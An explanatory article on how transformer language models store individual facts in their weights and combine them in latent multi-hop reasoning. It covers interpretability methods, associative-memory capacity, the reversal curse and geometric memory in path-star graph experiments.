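# How transformers connect facts stored in their weights

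## What it means to connect two stored facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many factual questions using only their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model that completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Lula" relies on its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A stored fact is one that a model can reproduce this way. Some questions require two stored facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can use the facts that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, but it has to connect them.

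Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use this prompt as their main example. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object:

- (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder)
- (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula)

A hop is one step from a subject through a relation to an object, so the question takes two hops. Stevie Wonder is the object of one fact and the subject of the other, but his name does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call him the bridge entity. If we treat relations as functions, we can write the question and its answer as mother(singer(Superstition)) = Lula. This notation assumes that each subject has exactly one object, which is a safer assumption for mothers than for singers, since many artists may cover the same song. Yang and colleagues used only cases where the object is the only one or the best known.

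### Three routes to the answer

A model with a search tool can look the facts up. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) includes the log of one such system, SLEUTH, working on a four-hop question: who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state that the performer of the album *Mingus Plays Piano* comes from? Over 11 turns, SLEUTH found the performer (Charles Mingus), his state (Arizona), its largest city (Phoenix) and the winner (Mario Andretti), noting each result before it went on. A rival system also found all the supporting paragraphs but ran out of time after 20 turns, so having the facts at hand does not guarantee that a system will connect them. Both systems got the facts from documents. Similarly, when a user types both facts into the prompt and asks for the singer's mother, the model has to combine them but need not have stored either.

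Without documents, a model can reach the answer by writing out the steps: the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, and Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. Both facts come from the weights, but the bridge entity appears in the text and the model makes one hop at a time. This written intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought.

The model may also complete the prompt with "Lula" straight away. If it got there by way of Stevie Wonder, it combined the two facts internally, without writing an intermediate step. This is latent composition, the main subject here, also called latent or implicit multi-hop reasoning. But the model may instead have learned the pair directly, perhaps because "Superstition" and "Lula" appeared together in a biography in the training text. Reaching the right answer without going through the bridge entity is called a shortcut. The output looks the same either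 way, which is one reason researchers look inside the model.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors from bottom to top. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the work of one layer as

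x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where x_i^ℓ is the vector at position i after layer ℓ. The layer takes the vector that comes up from below and adds two things to it, a contribution a from attention and a contribution m from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Since layers only ever add, one can picture a single running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream.

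Much factual recall takes place in the MLP layer, which transforms each position separately. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the early attention layers contribute more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the vector at "Superstition" can include information from "mother" and "singer", which come before it, and the vector at the final "is" can include information from the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that last vector once it has reached the top layer.

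A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. Suppose the model works out the name Stevie Wonder at layer 20. No lower layer can use the name during that pass, at any position, so if only the weights of layers 1 to 19 store the fact about his mother, the model cannot retrieve it until the pass ends. A chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written "Stevie Wonder", the name becomes part of the input, and the next pass processes it from the bottom layer up.

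### Four tasks that go by the same name

"Connecting facts" can mean at least four things. In the "Superstition" prompt, the question lays out the whole chain, from the song to the singer to his mother. The model supplies only the bridge entity (the singer) and the answer (his mother).

Other questions require comparing or intersecting facts. "Was Stevie Wonder born before Michael Jackson?" requires two birth dates, and "Which singer was born in Michigan and recorded for Motown?" requires finding a singer who fits both descriptions. Neither birth date depends on the other, so a model could in principle recall both in the same layers, whereas it has to identify a singer before it can recall who the singer's mother is.

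A model may also have to infer a rule behind many facts. Suppose separate training documents say that an unnamed function turns 2 into 7, 5 into 16 and 10 into 31, and a user later asks what the function is. No document contains the rule "multiply by three and add one", and the user repeats none of the examples. The model may even do some of this inference during training, as its weights settle on values that fit all the examples together.

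Finally, a model might connect two facts without being asked to. For example, it might store one fact from a paper about a disease and another from a paper about a drug, both involving the same protein, and mention the drug when asked only about the disease. The model has to find the relevant pair without a chain to follow, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of facts.

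Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. A model that gets from "Superstition" to Lula has followed a chain that someone else laid out, which is no evidence that it would have found the chain by itself. Another model might state the rule behind the function, because training had already built the rule into its weights, but fail on two-hop questions because it resolves the bridge entity in too high a layer.

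### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the logit lens. At the top of the network the model converts its last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this same step to a vector h from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W_U h)

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder for the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They took the vector at the end of the phrase, used the model's own output matrix, W_U, to turn it into a score for each token, and used softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Their measure was the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

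A high value there shows little more than that the name is readable at that point. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking. The logit lens also assumes that middle layers encode things in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a separate conversion for each layer. The Jacobian lens is another variant.

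Patching tests what an internal vector does by copying it from one run of the model into another. The two runs use prompts that differ in a single detail, such as "Superstition" in one and "Thriller" in the other. If pasting the vector at "Superstition" over the vector at "Thriller" changes the answer to "Lula", the pasted vector was sufficient to produce that answer. If the model no longer answers "Lula" when the "Thriller" vector is pasted into the "Superstition" run, the original vector was necessary.

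Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither of these results implies the other. If the answer depends on two components jointly, damaging either one destroys it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. When two components duplicate each other, repairing either is enough, and damaging only one has little effect. Researchers have found such duplication in real models among attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. Backup heads take over when the usual ones fail, so an important head looks less important than it is.

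A patching result also applies only to the prompts in the experiment and to what differs between them. The "Thriller" and "Superstition" prompts both ask about a mother, so comparing them cannot show which parts of the model deal with mothers. The vector at the song title carries both the title and anything the model has computed about the singer, so transplanting it cannot distinguish latent composition from a shortcut that goes directly from title to answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions.

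Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used patching to have a model describe its own internal vectors in words. Their prompt lists a few names, each with a short description (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung), and ends in a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's vector with the one they want to inspect, and the model then generates a name and description for it. This works on vectors from early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails, and it produces a phrase instead of a single token. For example, at the last token of "Alexander the Great", vectors from the lowest layers produced a description of Great Britain, later ones the Great Depression, and still later ones Alexander.

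The weakness is that the model keeps computing after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining layers can add information, so the method does not guarantee that the vector held everything in the output. In the running example, a vector that encoded only "the singer of this song" might become "Stevie Wonder" in the layers above the patch, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the original run had already made that hop.

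Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another. For example, researchers can stop the last position from attending to "Superstition" in certain layers by setting the relevant entry in the attention mask to minus infinity, then check whether the answer gets worse. If it does, the answer depended on information from that position in those layers, but that information could be the name Stevie Wonder or just the song title. A weak effect proves little, because the information may have reached the last position in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

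### A readable bridge entity may go unused

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected two-hop questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They ran Patchscopes at the end of the first hop, the position of "Superstition" in the running example, and the bridge entity came out in 41% to 78% of these failures, depending on the model. The test was lenient, since they tried many layers with three samples for each patch and one mention was enough. But it was equally lenient for correctly answered questions, and for Llama 3 8B the bridge entity came out in 46% of cases whether the answer was right or wrong. So how often the bridge entity was readable at that position does not explain why that model got some questions right and others wrong.

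Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses the bridge entity. They nudged the internal vector in the direction that makes "Stevie Wonder" more readable, and checked whether the model's completion of the two-hop prompt moved closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the most favourable layer, it did so in 61% to 65% of cases across three sizes of Llama 2, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the model uses the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that lower layers often retrieve the right bridge entity but higher layers then fail to use it.

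The order in which entities become readable also does not show the order in which the model uses them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops. On the four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position only at layer 5.6. This reversal did not appear on two-hop questions.

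Showing that a model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer requires interventions along the path between them. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) does this for two-hop questions in several languages. Layer-by-layer patching pointed to attention rather than the MLP layers, and a search of the attention heads found some that carry an already resolved bridge entity to the position where the model produces its answer. According to the paper, whether the model succeeds depends on how strongly those heads contribute at that position.

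## How a transformer stores and recalls one fact

To chain two facts, a model has to retrieve each from its weights. In the best-known account of how it retrieves one, Geva and colleagues (2023) divided recall into three steps. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the end of the subject's name. Information about the relation then moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention in later layers extracts the attribute that matches the relation from the subject's vector, and the model produces it as the next token. For "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the early layers would add facts about the singer to the vector at "Wonder", and attention would extract "Lula".

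### The evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They then used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions, to find the order in which information reaches the last position. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

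The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the name to see what the subject's vector contains by then, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost half. In GPT-2, it was only 4% for the average embedding of the name, before any layer had processed it. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%.

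Word overlap with Wikipedia is a crude measure of factual content. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so enrichment adds loose associations as well as facts.

To study the extraction step, the researchers identified the top-ranked token in each layer's attention output at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, this token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than pass on whatever is most prominent there. Some attention heads also seem to store facts. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked a token of the subject to the answer.

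### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers store knowledge is older than this account. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Each hidden unit i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key, and the function f turns negative matches into zero. The layer then adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matched.

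"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, a graduate student read the 25 text snippets that activated it most and found at least one pattern. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while in the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as snippets about television shows.

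The values were harder to interpret. From layer 11 upwards, a value's top token matched the word that followed the snippet that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any individual value. So the layer works like a memory, but these results do not show that each fact has its own entry.

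In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of patching, to look for the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model tended to lose the answer, and then restored one internal vector at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back a peak of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

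"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject, and conjectures that any one of those layers could hold any fact. To test this, the paper rewrites facts by changing a single MLP matrix, for instance so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

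### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) supports this broad outline. It found the same two active sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the subject's name and one in the middle-to-late layers at the last position. In three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, it found that only the late site was active. These models could not use the early pathway of the language model they were built on.

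Whether MLPs or attention matter more in the early layers depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compared 17 models and confirmed the early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen, the exception mentioned earlier, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, the effect of attention was concentrated in a single early layer. But disabling attention there with Meng and colleagues' procedure barely changed the result, and its contribution reappeared only when the researchers set its output to zero, so the conclusion about Qwen depends partly on the method.

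The larger correction is to the idea that a fact sits in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each. They first looked for the lowest layer at which they could freeze the subject's vector, so that higher layers could no longer change it, and still get the correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the account of early enrichment.

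Then they searched for the smallest set of layers that could produce the correct answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed vectors from a run about Bill Gates into the layers outside the set and checked whether the model still answered "German". The sets contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer. A third of the Llama sets and 79% of the Qwen sets skipped at least one layer. In more than 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers also produced the answer.

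These results count against Meng and colleagues' picture of how training stores facts, even though an edit can force a fact into one layer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a necessary step in the computation, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain why Hase and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the best layers to edit often differed from the layers that tracing identified. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether a model uses the backup routes in an ordinary run.

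Enrichment and extraction are also less separate than the three steps imply. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the finished subject vector to the higher layers and replaced everything below, Llama failed in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%. In those cases, the rest of the network also needed earlier versions of the vector.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar spread in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring any single early MLP layer had an effect of at most about 0.03. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, and also restoring the lowest layer's attention raised it to 0.94.

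### Storing many pairs in one matrix

A simple mathematical model shows how many facts can share the same weights. Take one relation, such as "mother", and give each subject a random key vector k_i and each object a random value vector v_i, all of length 1 and with d dimensions. To store n pairs, add up their outer products:

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

Each outer product is a d × d matrix, and so is their sum. Researchers call this construction an associative memory, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces it to Kohonen in 1972. Since the vectors are random, the vector for Stevie Wonder contains no information about who his mother is, so only W stores that link.

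To look up key k_i, compute a score for every candidate value v_j:

score(j) = v_jᵀ W k_i = Σ_m (v_j · v_m)(k_m · k_i)

For the correct value, j = i, the term with m = i equals 1 because every vector has length 1. The other terms are interference from the other stored pairs. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, positive or negative, so each interfering term is about 1/d in size. The signs are random, so n such terms add up like a random walk, to a total of about √n/d.

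With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the noise is about 100/1,000 = 0.1. The largest of the 10,000 wrong scores is about 0.4, so the correct value still scores well above the rest. With n = 100,000, the noise is about 0.3 and the largest wrong score is about 1.4, which is higher than the correct score in most lookups. A matrix with a million entries can therefore hold ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions, but not a hundred times as many.

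Better weights help a little. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) calculates the most pairs, p, that any such matrix can store if every key must rank its own value first:

p log p / d² = 1/2

For d = 1,000, with the natural logarithm, this gives roughly 46,000 pairs. With that many pairs, a plain sum of outer products would have noise of about 0.2 and would get many lookups wrong. An MLP layer has a nonlinear step between its two matrices, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that such a layer can store a number of pairs nearly proportional to its number of parameters.

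### How much a real model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information transformers can store by training them from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The researchers drew the details at random, so they could count the information exactly. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer add about 31 more, and the working city adds none because the employer determines it.

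After seeing each fact 1,000 times during training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and shapes. After 100 exposures, the figure was 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, one biography takes about 23 parameters to store, not counting the name, and a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

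Junk text in the training data also reduced how much useful material the models stored. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, the models stored a twentieth as much useful material at 100 exposures as they did without junk. Marking the start of the useful text with a special token raised this to half.

Models with no MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures. Attention can evidently store facts when there are no MLP layers to do so, which is consistent with the attention heads that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) found that small transformers stored two to eight times as many facts under a looser accuracy test, apparently because the attention layer took on part of the storage. The evidence that many trained models rely mainly on MLP layers for facts therefore describes how those models divide the task between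 MLP and attention layers, and other divisions are possible.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, made a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random token sequences and measured how far the trained models could compress that data. Their models only had to memorise random sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to extract facts from varied sentences, so the new figure does not simply replace the earlier one of 2 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimated a lower bound of about 2 bits per parameter for the small sets of extra weights that developers often train when they fine-tune a model.

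### Relations as linear maps

If the subject's vector already contains the answer after enrichment, reading it out could be simple. Hernandez and colleagues tested this in 2023. As *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their result, a single matrix and an offset can approximate the step from subject to object for a given relation R:

f_R(s) = W_R s + b_R

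Here s is the subject's vector. For the relation "capital city of", the same W_R and b_R would apply to Paris, Rome and every other capital. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) explains how to build the map by computing, for a few subjects, how small changes in the subject's vector change the object's vector, and then averaging the results.

The map also works for subjects outside that sample. Their facts cannot have come from the sample, so they must already be in the subjects' vectors. Unlike the memory W above, the matrix W_R therefore does not hold the individual pairs. It represents the relation and the extraction step, but not how enrichment filled the vector.

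The approximation is good for many relations but not for all. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes that it works better the more prominent the attribute is in the enriched vector. A measure based on this idea predicted which relations were close to linear in all seven models tested, even after controls for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared an answer. The paper also cites evidence that the same relation can be more or less linear depending on the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt. It is therefore risky to generalise from one relation that decodes well.

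### Facts have a direction

A model that has learned "A is B" often fails to give A when asked about B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. For example, a model may complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Lula" but be unable to say whose mother Lula is.

The associative memory's matrix W does contain the reverse link, since multiplying a value by the transpose, Wᵀv_i, gives back roughly the key k_i. But a forward pass multiplies by W, not Wᵀ, so to answer the reverse question the model needs a separate pair with Lula as the key and Stevie Wonder as the value. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for such reverse pairs at zero, so the correct reverse answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

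Inverse search is the same problem with more clues. Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and then gives her city, university and employer. A model trained on text in this order learns to go from the name to the details. To answer which person has that birth date and employer, the model needs links from the details to the name, but it had no practice predicting the name from them in training.

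The direct remedy is to train the model on each fact in both directions. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) had transformers memorise the connections of large artificial graphs, and found it important to include each connection in both directions. This may not be necessary for small graphs.

Other remedies change the training task. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides and tested them on four reversal benchmarks. The training helped only if it made the model predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Even then, their probes suggested that the model had stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

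Masked diffusion models, which also learn by filling in hidden words, show the curse much less. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that training a model to fill the blank in "___ is B" doesn't by itself explain why it can fill the one in "B is ___". In their one-layer analysis, the weights store evidence that A and B belong together, and word order affects only which positions the model attends to, so it can use the same evidence to fill either blank. This is closer to a shared record than what Coda-Forno and colleagues found, but the two groups studied different kinds of model, so both may be right.

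The direction in which facts are stored limits which chains a model can follow. With the two "Superstition" facts, a model can in principle get from the song to Lula, but going from Lula to a song by her son would require both facts in reverse.

### What a lookup table leaves out

Suppose a model stored these two facts purely as an associative memory. The lookup scores would be high for "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder and for Stevie Wonder with Lula. For "Superstition" with Lula, the score would be noise of size √n/d, just as it would be for two unrelated entities. An associative memory records only pairs that occurred together in training, so the model would have to look up Stevie Wonder from "Superstition" and then use the result to look up Lula. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning a chain of ℓ such lookups without guidance on the intermediate steps should take time exponential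 in ℓ. Their transformers nevertheless learned long chains on very large graphs. They attribute this to geometric memory, in which the positions of the entities' vectors reflect the wider structure of the facts.

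## How the layout of stored entities can show links never seen in training

Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare geometric memory to an atlas. A table of neighbouring countries has a row for Spain and Portugal and another for Spain and France, but none for France and Portugal. A map drawn from that table shows that France is two countries away from Portugal and that Finland is much further. A model that stores its facts like a map therefore holds information about pairs that its training data never contained.

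### Two ways to score a pair

Think of the entities as points in a graph and of each stored pair as a line, or edge, between two of them. When a prompt names an entity u, the model gives every candidate v a score. The lookup formula and the geometric formula are:

- Lookup: score(u, v) = Φ(v)ᵀ W Φ(u)
- Geometric: score(u, v) = Φ(v) · Φ(u)

In a lookup, the entity vectors are arbitrary and a matrix stores which entities are paired. Geometric storage has no such matrix, so training can raise a pair's score only by changing the two entities' vectors. If the data pairs A with B and B with C, the vectors for A and C both move towards B's, so they tend to end up near each other even though no training example contained both.

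In a lookup, all untrained pairs score near zero, so entities two steps apart look the same as entities two hundred steps apart. A geometric score falls gradually with distance, so a single comparison can give an approximate answer to some questions that would otherwise take several lookups in a row. But the gradual decline also makes it harder to tell a stored pair from one that is merely close.

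Both formulas are idealisations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of storage in a real network with many layers.

### A chain of five entities

Suppose that a model learns only the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. We can work out a good layout for these entities from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much each entity differs from its neighbours. Give each entity i a number x_i. The Laplacian L then produces, for each entity, the sum of its differences from the entities next to it:

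(Lx)_i = Σ (x_i − x_j), over all neighbours j of i

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, so that Lx = λx for some number λ. For the Laplacian, a small λ means that neighbours have similar values. The smallest λ is 0 and belongs to the list in which all five entities have the same value, which is useless as a map. The second eigenvector, with λ ≈ 0.38, gives these coordinates, up to scale:

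A = 0.95, B = 0.59, C = 0, D = −0.59, E = −0.95

We can check this at A, whose only neighbour is B. Their coordinates differ by 0.36, which matches 0.38 × 0.95. Along this line, A is 0.36 from B, 0.95 from C, 1.54 from D and 1.90 from E. The coordinates put A and E furthest apart, even though the two never appeared together in training.

One coordinate is not enough to recall the stored pairs, because C sits at zero and so has a dot product of zero with everything, including its own neighbours. Adding the third eigenvector at half its size fixes this. It gives the five entities second coordinates of 0.40, −0.15, −0.50, −0.15 and 0.40. Now all four trained pairs have positive dot products and all six untrained pairs have negative ones. The scores for A are:

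| Pair | Steps apart | In training? | Ideal lookup score | Distance on first coordinate | Dot product, both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | yes | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| A–C | 2 | no | 0 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| A–D | 3 | no | 0 | 1.54 | −0.62 |
| A–E | 4 | no | 0 | 1.90 | −0.74 |

So the same ten numbers can reproduce the training pairs and also rank the untrained ones by distance. But the margins are thin, and the trained pair B and C scores only 0.08. A's best match is A itself, at 1.07, so a network that stores pairs this way must somehow avoid outputting "A" when queried for A's neighbour.

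Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a version of the Laplacian that adjusts for how many neighbours each entity has. This changes the coordinates, especially at the ends of the chain. They explain how eigenvectors relate to distance using the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. Raising this matrix to the power ℓ gives the number of ℓ-step routes between any two entities. As ℓ grows, a few eigenvectors increasingly dominate the result, and a geometric memory keeps roughly only those.

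### The path-star experiment

A path-star graph has a central entity, the root, and many separate arms of equal length, each ending in a leaf. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed it in 2024 as a task that defeats models trained to predict the next token. They put a new graph in every prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had the model memorise one fixed graph and left it out of the prompt.

Their training data mixed edge examples and path examples. In edge examples, the model received an entity and had to output an adjacent one, and these examples covered every edge in the graph. In path examples, it received a leaf and had to output the whole path from the root to that leaf. The researchers used 75% of the leaves for path examples and tested the model on the rest, so for each test leaf the model had seen every edge on the arm but never the path. The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 arms with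 path lengths of 5, 6 or 10, and the models were 12-layer transformers trained from scratch.

The first step away from the root is the hard one because, with 10,000 arms, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the right arm. Every later entity is the next one along that arm. The transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen leaves in graphs of up to 50,000 entities, though accuracy wasn't perfect on every graph. To rule out help from the easy steps, the researchers also trained models on the first step alone, and these also chose the right arm for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy.

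With the graph in the prompt, next-token training failed on graphs of 2, 10 and 20 arms, and accuracy stayed at chance. During training the model is given the correct path so far, so it learns to find the last entity in the list of edges and copy the one that follows. This method gets every step right except the first. The model must learn the first step without help from the others, and it guesses an arm and follows it to the wrong leaf.

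The training objective partly causes this failure. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studied small star graphs given in the prompt and described how models trained to predict several tokens at once work backwards from the end of the path. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues changed the objective in a similar way, their model also learned the path from right to left. On the memorised graph, however, it learned the steps in no particular order, which suggests that it found a different solution.

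Models can also learn some structure from a prompt, so the path-star contrast does not show that they can learn layouts only in their weights. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a language model read random walks on a hidden 4 × 4 grid and inferred steps the walks had left out.

### Reversed edges, Mamba and harder graphs

On the large graphs, the model needed each edge in both directions. When the training edges all pointed away from the root, transformers did badly at writing paths in either direction. Transformers given only edges pointing towards the root could often write the path from leaf to root on the smaller of these graphs, since each entity has just one predecessor, but they failed to write the path from root to leaf. This looks like the reversal curse, although the researchers could not tell whether the missing edges damaged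 the layout or only the model's ability to use it.

In a repeat of the main experiments, Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention, also reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen leaves. When trained on edges alone, it developed a clearer layout than the transformer did.

They also tried a harder graph in which every entity except the leaves has two onward branches. When path training included some leaves of a branch and the test used others, the transformer found many of the unseen paths. It did much worse, though still better than chance, when path training left out whole branches. This second test is closer to the original one, because no part of a test path appears in a training path.

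Poveda's *Geometric Memory* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, describes a partial attempt to reproduce the results. On a graph of 1,111 entities, the model found about 60% of the paths, where the original paper led him to expect about 100%. He ran out of computing credits at epoch 1,231 of 10,000 in a run with 1,000 arms, when the model had memorised its training data but scored 0% on the test. That run is weak evidence against the original claim, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that gains appear only after a couple of thousand epochs. Poveda did reproduce the contrast between trainable and frozen vectors on the first step, with accuracies of 100% and 33%. He did not test Mamba.

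### How ten steps become one

A model using a lookup table would have to work back from a given leaf to the root one entity at a time. Training rewards only the right final answer, so a model that has learned nine of ten steps correctly may do no better than one that has learned none. For this reason, Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect learning to take exponential time, although they acknowledge that existing theorems do not prove this for their exact task.

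In a geometric memory, all the vectors on one arm can cluster around a common direction. The model then compares the leaf's vector with the vectors of the entities next to the root and picks the closest. The length of the arm doesn't matter, because the model does not follow the links one by one.

The researchers found such clusters. A leaf's vector was closer to the first entity on its own arm than to those on other arms, including for arms whose paths the model had not been trained on. When they froze the entity vectors at random values, the model had not learned the task after 50,000 epochs. They call this preliminary evidence, since a frozen model might have built a layout in a higher layer.

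The path-star task is unusually well suited to this method. To choose the first step, the model needs only to identify which arm a leaf belongs to, and a rough layout is enough for that. All the edges also represent the same relation, whereas a chain such as mother(singer(Superstition)) involves different ones. Closeness alone is not enough to distinguish a singer's mother from his son or his record label.

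### Why the layout is a puzzle

The layout also appeared when the researchers trained models on edges alone, without path-finding practice. When they then trained such a model on the first step of the path, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen leaves, but the accuracy soon collapsed with further training. The model had therefore built a usable layout without practice at multi-step questions, though such practice may help.

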